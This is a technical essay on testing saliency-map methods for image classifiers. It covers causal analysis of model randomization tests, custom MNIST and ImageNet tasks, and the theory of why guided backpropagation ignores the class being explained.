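$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x) \tag{1}$$

This is the test that Adebayo and colleagues ran if the sum includes only "natural" tasks, such as standard MNIST. Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to limit the test to natural tasks when the aim is to rule out a method.

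### An example with two tasks

Their simplest case has two tasks with equal prior probability. One is standard MNIST. The other, the deletion task, removes the bottom half of the digit in half of its images, and the network has to determine whether anything is missing. Suppose the standard task produces a certain picture of an intact 3 with probability $p$. The deletion task leaves only half of its digits intact, so it produces the same picture with probability $p/2$. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the standard task for this picture is

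$$\Pr(\text{standard} \mid x) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\, p}{\frac{1}{2}\, p + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{p}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and the deletion task gets the remaining 1/3.

A toy example uses saliency maps with two invented values, one for the top half of the digit and one for the bottom half. In this example, a network trained on the standard task gets the same map as an untrained network, which is roughly what happened with guided backpropagation in 2018. A network trained on the deletion task gets a map concentrated on the bottom half.

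| | Top half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Map, untrained network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Map, trained on the standard task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Map, trained on the deletion task | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Difference for the standard task, weight 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference for the deletion task, weight 1/3 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| $\Lambda(x)$ | −0.13 | 0.13 |

The method passes when the sum includes both tasks, because the effect is then nonzero, but it would fail with the standard task alone because the effect would be zero.

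The differences can also cancel, because they can be positive or negative. Suppose training on the standard task does change the map, to 0.7 for the top and 0.3 for the bottom. Its difference from the untrained map is now 0.2 and −0.2. Adding two thirds of this difference to one third of the other task's, −0.4 and 0.4, gives zero in both halves. Equation 1 therefore gives an effect of zero, even though training on either task changes the map.

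Hernán and Robins (2020) show the same thing in their textbook *Causal Inference* with a population of 20 Greek gods. Heart transplants raise the goddesses' risk of death from 40 to 60 percent and lower the male gods' from 60 to 40 percent, so the overall risk stays at 50 percent. They think exact cancellation is probably rare, but partial cancellation would also make an effect look smaller than it is. So while a nonzero $\Lambda(x)$ proves that a map depends on the network, a zero doesn't prove that the map is independent of it.

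Measuring a distance between the two maps for each task, and averaging only afterwards, solves this problem. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the standard task in the cancelling example contributes 0.4 and the deletion task 0.8, and the weighted average is 0.53. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, did something similar in a later causal study of saliency methods. They replaced the subtraction of two maps $a$ and $b$ with

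$$k(a, a) - 2k(a, b) + k(b, b)$$

where $k$ is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. With the kernel they mostly used, $k(a, b) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert a - b \rVert^2)$, this equals $2 - 2\exp(-\gamma \lVert a - b \rVert^2)$. It is zero for identical maps and positive for all others, so nothing can cancel. Their own reason for the change was that they needed a single number per comparison, and that subtracting images pixel by pixel often isn't meaningful. Three other kernels gave much the same picture.

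### Whether the task is a confounder

Equation 1 measures the effect for one fixed image, and fixing the image already blocks the path $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$, because the image lies in the middle of it. Pearl and colleagues discuss a graph of the same shape, in which socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and the decision to take a drug, and weight affects recovery. Adjusting for weight is enough to estimate the drug's effect, even if nobody recorded the patients' status. For the effect at one particular weight, they add, "no summation is required". By the same reasoning, Yona and Greenfeld's graph doesn't require a sum over tasks.

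The graph has no arrow from the task to the map, so the task can affect the map only through the image and the switch. Once we fix the image and set the switch to 1, the map would have to be the same for every task, which makes the sum pointless. But the argument depends on the digit classifier and the network that looks for missing halves having different maps. The graph needs an arrow from $T$ to $S$ to represent how the task shapes the map through the trained weights.

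That arrow creates a new back-door path, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow S$, which fixing the image does not block. Conditioning on the task would then be necessary, and Equation 1 would be a true correction for confounding. But the path depends on its first arrow, from the task to $M$, which is hard to defend. $M$ records whether the trained or the untrained network produced the map. The experimenter decides this, and a model randomization test uses both networks on every image. In the drug example, women chose the drug more often than men, but using MNIST doesn't make trained networks more common than untrained ones. The task instead determines which network the word "trained" refers to.

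Without the arrow into $M$, no back-door path remains. The situation is like a randomized experiment, where Pearl and colleagues point out that no adjustment is necessary. It is better in one respect, because a computer can produce both maps for the same image, while a drug trial can't show the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug.

The arrow would make sense if $M$ stood for the network's weights, which depend on the training data. Confounding would then be a danger in some studies. For example, a researcher who compared a digit classifier's maps for digits with a photo classifier's maps for photographs couldn't tell whether differences came from the networks or from the pictures. The randomization test avoids this by using the same picture for both maps.

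Karimi and colleagues addressed this point in their own graph. Their treatment was the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the optimizer or the strength of regularization. The hyperparameters of their 30,000 small networks were drawn independently at random, so no back-door path leads from the data to the treatment. They acknowledged that the data may affect the weights, but they did not study the weights as the treatment.

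### The task as an effect modifier

The task is better described as an effect modifier. Hernán and Robins use this term for a variable if the average effect of the treatment varies with it. In one of their examples, an experiment randomly assigns heart transplants in hospitals that differ in quality of care, and the transplant may save lives only in the good hospitals. The graph has an arrow from quality of care to death but none from quality of care to transplant, and the task has the same position in the repaired graph. This is an inference from the textbook's definitions, since the book doesn't discuss saliency maps and Yona and Greenfeld don't use the term "effect modifier".

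Equation 1 is the same on this view, since it still averages over the tasks that could have produced the image, but it now gives an average of several effects instead of correcting a biased estimate. If the task were a confounder, the 2018 result for digits would be wrong, and a suitable adjustment would yield the right one. No adjustment will change the result if the task is an effect modifier, because the result was right for MNIST and ImageNet. Only experiments on other tasks can show whether guided backpropagation would fail on them too.

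In their introduction, Yona and Greenfeld described the choice of task as "a form of selection bias that may confound the results". Hernán and Robins distinguish the two terms, using "confounding" for a common cause of treatment and outcome and "selection bias" for the distortion that comes from conditioning on a common effect. Testing a method only on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet involves a narrow selection of tasks, but neither confounding nor selection bias in these senses. The average effect over a wider selection could well be different. Hernán and Robins make the same point about the transplants, which would have looked harmful overall in a population with more women.

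The task may also be a stand-in for the property that actually affects the result. Hernán and Robins imagine that transplants turn out differently for Greeks and Romans only because surgery is better in Greece. Nationality then predicts the effect, but changing someone's passport wouldn't alter it. Standard MNIST and the deletion task differ in their images, labels, number of classes and difficulty. The property that matters is presumably whether the trained network ought to use different parts of the image from the untrained one. Changing the task changes that property along with the others, so if a map changes in one task and stays the same in another, we can't tell why from that comparison alone.

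### Who chooses the tasks

Anyone using Equation 1 must choose a probability for each task. Yona and Greenfeld gave their two tasks equal probability. In the invented example, where only the deletion task changes the map, the result for an intact digit depends on the chosen probabilities as follows.

| Prior probability of the deletion task | Its weight for an intact digit | $\Lambda(x)$, bottom half |
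|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 | 0.818 | 0.327 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Whoever sets the prior can therefore get any value between 0 and 0.4. Yona and Greenfeld claimed only that the effect is clearly not zero for some distributions over tasks. This is a modest claim, because one task with a nonzero difference is enough to construct such a distribution.

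The image somewhat restricts the choice of task, because a task that could never have produced it gets a weight of zero, whatever its prior. A digit with its bottom half missing never occurs in standard MNIST, so only the deletion task counts for that image. The deletion task also counts for ordinary digits because it leaves half of the digits intact. Yona and Greenfeld also tried a task made up entirely of pasted pairs of photographs. That task contributes nothing to Equation 1 for an ordinary single photograph, so it can show only how the method behaves on pasted pairs.

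Epidemiologists face a related difficulty when one word covers several treatments. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for at least three months and others stop sooner, so "starting" has several versions. An estimated effect then applies only to settings with the same mix of versions as the sample. Similarly, "trained" has a different version for each task, so an effect averaged over an invented mix of tasks applies only to that mix.

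Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, found a further problem with lumping treatments together. Even under random assignment, the weights behind the average effect of an aggregated treatment are not unique, and some can be negative. Equation 1 avoids this problem because its weights are explicit and are probabilities. A report that a map changed "after training", pooled over many tasks without stated weights, could have it.

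The appropriate distribution of tasks depends on who is asking. According to *Unraveling Causality*, a review of epidemiological methods, a measure of effect is not defined until the target population is clear. Hernán and Robins mention a policy maker who is considering adding fluoride to a whole country's water. The policy maker mainly needs the average effect over everyone, because the programme will reach every household. A developer adding a saliency method to a widely used software library is in a similar position. The developer would want weights that reflect what users' networks do, and so would probably give artificial tasks like the deletion task very little weight.

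For an engineer debugging one bird classifier, the task is fixed, so the sum in Equation 1 has a single term, the difference between the maps of that classifier and its untrained version. Results on other tasks don't change this term, but they can help the engineer interpret it. If a saliency method has responded correctly to training on other tasks, it is easier to attribute a small difference for the bird classifier to similarity between the two models' correct maps.

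### Two readings of "independent of the model"

Adebayo and colleagues stated their finding in stronger and weaker terms. In the stronger version, from their abstract, some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". Read literally, this means that such a method gives the same map for the same image on any two networks with the same architecture, whatever the task. Statisticians call this kind of claim a sharp null hypothesis, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* defines as no effect of the exposure on any unit in the target population. A single counterexample refutes it, even if the task is artificial and however little weight anyone gives that task. Yona and Greenfeld supplied one by showing that guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for an intact digit before and after training on the deletion task.

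In fact the 2018 study already contained a counterexample in its label randomization test, where the guided backpropagation maps visibly changed.

The 2018 paper uses more cautious wording elsewhere. Guided backpropagation and its variants show "minimal sensitivity" to the tests, and their maps remain "almost unchanged" when a single layer becomes random. This suggests a different claim, that the maps depend too little on the model, or not on the aspects that a user cares about. A counterexample doesn't refute this claim. Suppose a method's map is 90% edge detector and 10% correct map, and that in the invented example the correct map for the deletion task differs from the untrained one by −0.4 and 0.4. The method's map then changes by −0.04 and 0.04, and with a weight of 1/3 Equation 1 gives −0.013 and 0.013. The effect isn't zero, so the method passes, although most of its map would look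 the same for any network.

Yona and Greenfeld came close to this conclusion. They accepted that nobody should debug a network with a method independent of that network. But both guided backpropagation and the vanilla gradient passed their revised test, and they warned that the requirement may be "too weak" to tell saliency methods apart. The cautious claim still rests on the unchecked premise about the correct maps. To test it, a researcher would have to compare the change in a method's map with the change in the correct map.

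Karimi and colleagues compared saliency maps against the network's prediction, in what they called a causal edition of the 2018 study. They measured how much changing the hyperparameters altered the prediction for an image and how much it altered the map, then correlated the two effects across networks of similar accuracy. For the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was higher in more accurate networks but stayed moderate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the hyperparameters' influence on the map did not go through the prediction. Grad-CAM had passed the 2018 checks, so passing them didn't guarantee a close link between map and prediction. The study did not include guided backpropagation, and all its networks had three convolutional layers and fewer than 5,000 weights and biases.

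The prediction is also an imperfect measure of whether the map should change. Two accurate networks can both recognize a ship, one by its hull and the other by the water around it. The correct map then differs between the networks even though the prediction is the same, and this would lower the method's correlation.

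## Custom tasks that separate the method from the task

Nobody knows how training changes the correct saliency map for ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld therefore altered MNIST and ImageNet to create tasks where they thought they knew how it would change, and tested the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation on those tasks.

### What a custom task has to achieve

In a useful custom task, the label depends on only one region of the image, so the correct map for a well-trained network should lie in that region. An untrained network must also respond to pixels outside it. Otherwise the correct maps for the two networks agree, and a method that returns similar maps for both may be right. The task must also require the intended region for high accuracy, because the designer knows which region determines the label but not which regions the network uses.

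Yona and Greenfeld tried to separate the method from the task by using images that contain part of an object or several objects. In a standard MNIST image, the digit is the only thing a network can respond to, whether or not it has been trained. If the image also contains a rectangle, only a network trained to read digits should respond more to the digit than to the rectangle. They acknowledged that they knew the correct maps only because they had designed the tasks so that a network had to use one object and ignore the other to do well.

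### Digits with a missing half

Yona and Greenfeld's network reached perfect accuracy on the deletion task, in which half of the images lack half of their digit. Its guided backpropagation maps of intact digits clearly differed from those of an untrained network.

According to the paper's text, the bottom half is missing, but according to the caption under the maps, it is the top half. This discrepancy doesn't affect the claim that the map changed, but it does affect any claim that the map is accurate, because whether a map concentrated on the lower half is right depends on which description is correct.

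Even with that settled, the correct map isn't obvious. If the bottom half is missing, the strokes stop at the middle of the image. A network could detect ink anywhere in the lower half, or only in a narrow band just below the middle. Either strategy might give excellent accuracy, but the correct maps would be different.

Yona and Greenfeld reported a nonzero effect for both methods, but the maps they printed for this task come only from guided backpropagation. This is a small gap, since the vanilla gradient had already passed on standard MNIST.

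### Two networks trained on the same images

For another task, they randomly added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99 percent test accuracy. With both saliency methods, the map for the shape network highlighted the shape and the map for the digit network highlighted the digit. Both maps also looked different from the one for an untrained network.

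This is the best of their designs because both trained networks are given the same images, so differences between the maps can't come from the images. The number of classes still differs, with three for the shapes and ten for the digits. An edge detector would have outlined both objects every time, so guided backpropagation must have responded to something the networks had learned from their labels.

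The correct maps are less certain than they look. When an image has no added shape, the shape network must classify the shape as absent, and it is unclear which pixels a map should highlight. The digit network may also use the shape, even though the shape carries no information about which digit is present. If a rectangle lies across a 3, for example, the network may recognize the 3 better by detecting the rectangle and discounting it. Statisticians use the term suppressor for a variable that is not associated with the label but helps remove noise from one that is. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that a watermark overlapping an object could act as a suppressor in image classification. Some response to an overlapping shape could therefore be correct even for the digit network.

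### Pairs of photographs

The third task uses TinyImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Yona and Greenfeld picked ten classes and divided them into two groups:

- acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream and gondola
- wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone and baboon

Each new image joins a photograph from the first group to one from the second, in random positions, and takes its label from the first photograph. An espresso next to a baboon is therefore labeled "espresso", wherever the espresso is. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet on these pairs until its test accuracy was about 77 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five equally common classes.

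They compared this network with the same pretrained network before fine-tuning and with a random ResNet-18. For the fine-tuned network, both methods gave positive scores only to the relevant photograph, an espresso in the example they discussed. For the other two networks, the methods gave positive scores to both photographs.

The pretrained network is a useful addition because it had learned a great deal about photographs but not the rule for labelling pairs. The maps therefore seem to depend on what a network has learned, not just on whether it has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld expected the pretrained network's map to cover both photographs, but a network that already recognizes espressos might well base its espresso score on the espresso without any fine-tuning.

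The maps also explain the score of the true label, but the network chose a different label in about 23 percent of test images. For those images, high accuracy is no reason to think the network was using the right photograph.

### The limits of the evidence

Yona and Greenfeld presented this work at XAI4Debugging, a NeurIPS 2021 workshop. It shows example maps from two saliency methods but gives no similarity scores, so readers can see that the maps differ, but not by how much or how often across a test set. The 2018 study had warned against relying on visual inspection alone. Yona and Greenfeld also used random networks that were random in every layer, rather than randomizing layer by layer, so they couldn't tell which layers guided backpropagation had responded to.

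Their explanation requires guided backpropagation to show almost no change on standard MNIST digits and a clear change on the deletion task. A more serious gap is that they measured neither change and displayed only the one on the deletion task. For standard digits, they cited Adebayo and colleagues, who had reported no change for any of their networks, including a convolutional network trained on MNIST. A difference between the two studies in the network, the random weights or how the maps were displayed could also make one pair of maps look more different than the other.

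If Yona and Greenfeld's own network had also shown a visible change on standard MNIST, guided backpropagation would still have responded to training, which contradicts the claim that it is independent of the model. But the difference in task could not explain why the method failed in 2018. The images with digits and shapes avoid this problem because both trained networks come from the same study.

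### Simple tasks and complicated reasoning

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, raised a more general objection to assuming which map is correct. Suppose a network has to detect baseball bats in photographs. We would expect it to rely on the bat, but it may infer the bat from a hitter and a glove. The correct map then highlights the hitter and the glove, and an evaluation that checks whether maps highlight the bat will penalize a faithful method. This can happen even when the network is accurate and the task is simple. Kim and colleagues were criticizing evaluations that compare maps with the object a person would expect to matter. They did not discuss Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, but the objection applies to those too.

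To fix this, they controlled the network's reasoning and then checked it. They generated black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10) and a small box (4 by 4). Any of the objects can be absent, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image. A rule assigns labels to the kinds, and a network trains on every kind that has a label.

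Kim and colleagues then measured accuracy on new images, separately for each kind. Some kinds differ in only one object, so comparing predictions for them shows whether that object affects the predictions. A network that had learned a shortcut would misclassify at least one kind. Accuracy was 100 percent for every kind under the two simplest rules, and the lowest accuracy for any kind under the five more complex rules was 90 percent.

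The table gives the correct map under each of their seven rules for a picture with the letter B and the large box but not the small one.

| Rule | Label of this picture | Objects the map should highlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 1 | Large box |
| 0 for A, 1 for B | 1 | Letter |
| 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 0 | None |
| If the small box is present, 1 with the large box and 0 without it; if not, 0 for A and 1 for B | 1 | Letter |
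| If the large box is present, 1 with the small box and 0 without it; if not, 0 for A and 1 for B | 0 | Large box |
| If the small box is present, 0 for A and 1 for B; if not, 1 with the large box and 0 without it | 1 | Large box |
| If the large box is present, 0 for A and 1 for B; if not, 1 with the small box and 0 without it | 1 | Large box and letter |

Five of the rules label this picture 1, but the correct map varies among them, so the picture and the prediction are not enough to work out what the network used.

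Kim and colleagues scored each saliency map by the share of its total value that fell on the relevant objects, and counted a share above half as a success. Under the two simple rules, all methods succeeded on average except the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, a close relative of guided backpropagation. Under the complex rules, every method did worse. Integrated Gradients was among the best, but it highlighted essentially every object regardless of the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

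Even under a simple rule, part of the map's value also went to irrelevant objects instead of the relevant ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below one half, even under the simple rules.

The black background probably exaggerates the gap between the methods. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline automatically gives black pixels an attribution of zero, while the speckle in a vanilla gradient map can spread over the whole background and lower the method's score. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Yona and Greenfeld's impression that the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation both give accurate maps. The two studies agree that neither of these two methods is clearly better than the other, since Kim and colleagues found both weak.

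### Which custom tasks the objection affects

If guided backpropagation produces different maps of the same image for two networks, the method depends on the network, regardless of how either network reaches its output. The objection therefore does not refute Yona and Greenfeld's counterexample. It does weaken their further claim that the maps were accurate, to different degrees in their three tasks.

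The pairs of photographs are the most vulnerable to this problem. The network's accuracy is only 77 percent, and it has to decide both which photograph is relevant and what that photograph shows. Recognizing the baboon could help it choose, because the other photograph must then be the relevant one. If the network works by elimination, the correct map covers both photographs, and a map that highlights only the espresso is wrong even though it looks right.

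In the deletion task, the network's accuracy is perfect, but how it uses the image is unknown. The task with digits and shapes is the least exposed to this problem, since accuracy is 99 percent and the irrelevant object gives no information about the label. The network may still suppress that object, and Yona and Greenfeld did not test for this, for example by removing the object and checking whether the prediction changed.

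### When the relevant object can be in either place

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ran this check on a similar task and got a less favourable result. Each image in their BlockMNIST data has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains an uninformative square pattern. Their networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged.

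Yet the vanilla gradient highlighted both blocks for a ResNet-18 and for a multi-layer perceptron. Guided backpropagation and four other methods did the same. In a version of the data where the digit was always on top, the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the map for one image also highlights places where the informative object appears in other images, which they called feature leakage.

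A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has two positions, one of which contains the label, +1 or −1, and the other contains 0. The function $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ then classifies every image correctly. For the image $(1, 0)$, its gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the map gives the empty position as much weight as the informative one. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for an idealized, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Among the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest margin, at least one has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the label can appear and zero everywhere else.

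Whether the gradient is wrong here depends on what a correct map should show. Putting a 1 in the empty position would raise the score, so the map is correct as a measure of sensitivity. But the empty position contributes nothing to this image's score. Shah and colleagues granted that the gradient's behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but worried that users would think the highlighted pattern was important for the prediction. The designer of a custom task therefore has to choose between sensitivity and contribution before calling any map correct. Yona and Greenfeld said only that the map should highlight the object that determines the label.

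In their pairs of photographs, the relevant picture also appeared in either position, but their maps showed no leakage. The difference might come from the photographs, the pretraining on ImageNet or the small number of maps they displayed.

The vanilla gradient result also shows that passing the randomization test guarantees little. On four other image data sets, Shah and colleagues found no correlation between the gradient's values before and after training, so training strongly affects its output. On BlockMNIST, the method still highlighted a block that the network did not need.

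### Measuring the correct map instead of assuming it

Some recent benchmarks still assume that the network uses the intended object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places coloured shapes on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct map, because the background doesn't predict the class. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues instead that correct maps derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for handcrafted models. Using a handcrafted model would remove the doubt about the network's reasoning, but such a model has no training process, so it can't replace the trained network in a randomization test.

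Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measured the correct map instead. They distinguished the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the network's output. To find the latter, they removed one part $S_j$ of the image at a time and recorded the change in the output:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

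The images were silhouettes of artificial birds from the earlier FunnyBirds benchmark, with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in its training data, so removing a part doesn't produce a kind of image that is unfamiliar to the network. The network doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because $g_j$ describes its actual behavior.

The vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients both scored about 0.38 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. They scored 0.50 and 0.51, respectively, on a second measure, where a random map scores 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation.

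Removing one part at a time can miss redundant evidence. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing just one may change nothing, and both then score zero. But the same measurement would work on an untrained network, so it could show how much the correct map changes with training, which neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Yona and Greenfeld measured.

Clark and colleagues came closer to a quantitative version of the experiment with digits and shapes. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. They rated a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture with probability 0.92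 on similar data, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

They then computed maps of the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, for all the networks. Adding the watermark raised the ratio of the average score in its area to the average for the whole picture from about 1 to about 2, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the saliency method. Whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3 percent.

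From Yona and Greenfeld's figures, one would expect training to have a much larger effect. However, Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and Deconvolution, but not the vanilla gradient or guided backpropagation. They also did not measure the correct maps. All of these might include the watermark, because a network trained with uninformative watermarks may use them as suppressors, and a watermark may disrupt the output of a network trained without them. Clark and colleagues rejected suppression as the main cause because it predicts higher scores for networks trained with uninformative watermarks than for networks trained without any, and they observed the reverse.

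They concluded that the maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the test image, and warned that a benchmark will overrate a method if the relevant region stands out. This is a reason to doubt many custom tasks, but not the one with digits and shapes. In that task, both the digit and the shape stand out against the blank background, yet the maps still switched from one to the other when the network changed.

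## What guided backpropagation depends on and what it ignores

When Yona and Greenfeld swapped a network trained to read digits for one trained to recognize shapes, the guided backpropagation map went from highlighting the digit to highlighting the shape. The maps therefore depend on training. Yet several groups have found that explaining a different class or randomizing the last layer barely changes them. These findings are compatible because a map can depend on the model in some ways and not others.

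### Weights, later layers and the class

A method depends on trained weights if replacing the trained network with an untrained one changes its map. It depends on the later layers if randomizing only those layers changes the map. It is class-sensitive if its maps for "espresso" and "gondola" differ when the picture and the network are the same.

A method that ignores the last layer's weights must also ignore the class being explained. The last layer computes the score of class $k$ as $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the layer before it and $v_k$ holds the last layer's weights for that class. Explaining class $j$ instead of class $k$ replaces $v_k$ with $v_j$ and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. But a method that ignores the class may still depend on other weights, since it could respond strongly to the early layers and ignore everything above them.

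The custom tasks test only whether the map depends on trained weights somewhere in the network, because the networks in each comparison can differ in every layer, whether one is untrained or both are trained. For each network and image, Yona and Greenfeld computed a map for one class, either the predicted label or the true one. They never computed a map for a second class with the same network, or randomized only the last layer.

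### Why a random network returns the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a network with random weights. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. With $y_j$ for the $j$-th patch of the image and $w_i$ for the $i$-th filter, the score of class $k$ is

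$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} V_{ij,k}\,\max(w_i \cdot y_j,\, 0)$$

where $V_{ij,k}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives to filter $i$ at patch $j$. Each patch then adds the following to the map, at its own place in the image:

$$\text{vanilla: } \sum_i V_{ij,k}\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\; w_i \qquad\quad \text{guided: } \sum_i \max(V_{ij,k}, 0)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\; w_i$$

Both methods add up the filters that fired on the patch. The vanilla gradient counts some of them positively and others negatively, and guided backpropagation leaves out the negative ones.

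Now draw all the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. A filter fires if it points less than 90 degrees away from the patch. Among the filters that fire, the components at right angles to the patch are as often positive as negative, so they cancel. The components along the patch are all positive, so they add up. Counting silent filters as zero, the average is

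$$\mathbf{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y_j > 0]\; w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

which is a rescaled copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation multiplies this by the average of $\max(V, 0)$, which is positive, so the copy survives. The vanilla gradient multiplies it by the average of $V$, which is zero, so the copy disappears and only noise remains. If there are enough filters and the patches have similar lengths, the copies join up into the input image, whatever class $k$ is.

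The mechanism can be seen in a two-pixel patch, (1, 0), with the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter is present twice, once with class weight +1 and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) fire. In the vanilla gradient, the two copies of each filter cancel and the result is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with weight +1 and returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. In a real random network, the class weights don't pair off exactly, and the mismatch produces the noise.

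The averages settle quickly only if the filters are small. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimated that at most about a thousand filters would be needed to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognizable image of a cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. On a smaller version of the picture, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units couldn't match a convolutional network with 64 filters. Depth made little difference. Nie and colleagues showed that the signal reaching the first layer of a deep random network is still roughly Gaussian with mean zero, and in a random VGG-16, a common image classifier with 16 layers of weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the input.

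This fills a gap in the 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, whose one-filter example explained edges in the vanilla gradient but not the behaviour of guided backpropagation. It also matters for the premise that trained and untrained networks have different correct maps. If the correct map is the one that shows sensitivity, then the correct map for this idealized random network is noise, and a clean copy of the picture is wrong. We can then argue against guided backpropagation without comparing the random network with a trained one.

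Yona and Greenfeld's point about location is partly right. On an MNIST digit, a filter without a bias cannot activate on a blank patch, so even the noise stays close to the strokes. But the strokes in the untrained network's map are crisp because of the guided rule.

### What training adds

Trained weights aren't independent Gaussian draws, so Nie and colleagues relied on a looser argument for trained networks. Learned filters respond to only a small part of all possible patches. A patch that activates none of them falls into what Nie and colleagues call a "dead zone" and disappears from the map. Filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so smooth patches are among the first to disappear. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, leaving a map that is a partial copy of the picture.

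The next step concerns the class. VGG-16 has fully connected layers on top of its convolutional ones. Suppose that all units in the first fully connected layer have about the same guided backpropagation map, $F(x)$. The map for class $k$ is a weighted sum of these maps, with weights $a_{m,k}$ that the guided rule never allows to be negative. After normalization it is

$$\frac{\sum_m a_{m,k}\, F(x)}{\sum_m a_{m,k}} = F(x)$$

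and the class has dropped out. The ban on negative weights matters because the units' maps will in practice differ a little. Signed weights could cancel what the maps have in common and bring out the differences, but an average with non-negative weights keeps the common part.

The supposition has little support. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random and found that the histograms of their incoming weights looked alike. A histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which input, so two units with the same histogram can still respond to different things. The claim about trained networks therefore rests mainly on experiments.

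The largest of these experiments used 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the Euclidean distance between the maps for two randomly chosen class scores per image. The average distance was much larger for the vanilla gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. However, a large distance shows only that a map changes with the class, not that it highlights the right pixels. In the random network, the vanilla gradient is mostly noise, so the two maps are far apart even though neither contains information about its class.

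They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The vanilla gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. This is a single image, but the result agrees with the distances.

In a further experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the layers above it random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once the trained weights reached the first layer of the last convolutional block, loading the remaining layers, including the fully connected ones that turn features into a decision, made almost no difference. They then randomized one layer at a time in the trained network. The map turned blurry when the first layer was random, kept much of the background when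 the random layer was in the third block, and stayed clean when it was in the fifth.

Guided backpropagation depends on trained weights, mostly those in the early layers. It behaves much like an edge detector, but Nie and colleagues found that it also filtered out some background patches that a simple linear edge detector marked.

### Why products of non-negative matrices lose the class

Guided backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that replace the derivative with a custom relevance score as they work back through the network. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that most of these methods ignore the later layers, and proved why for an important subset of them.

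Their proof covers methods that pass back only positive contributions. If unit $j$ has relevance $r_j$, its input $h_i$ with weight $w_{ij}$ receives a share in proportion to its positive contribution:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(w_{ij} h_i,\, 0)}{\sum_{l} \max(w_{lj} h_l,\, 0)}\; r_j$$

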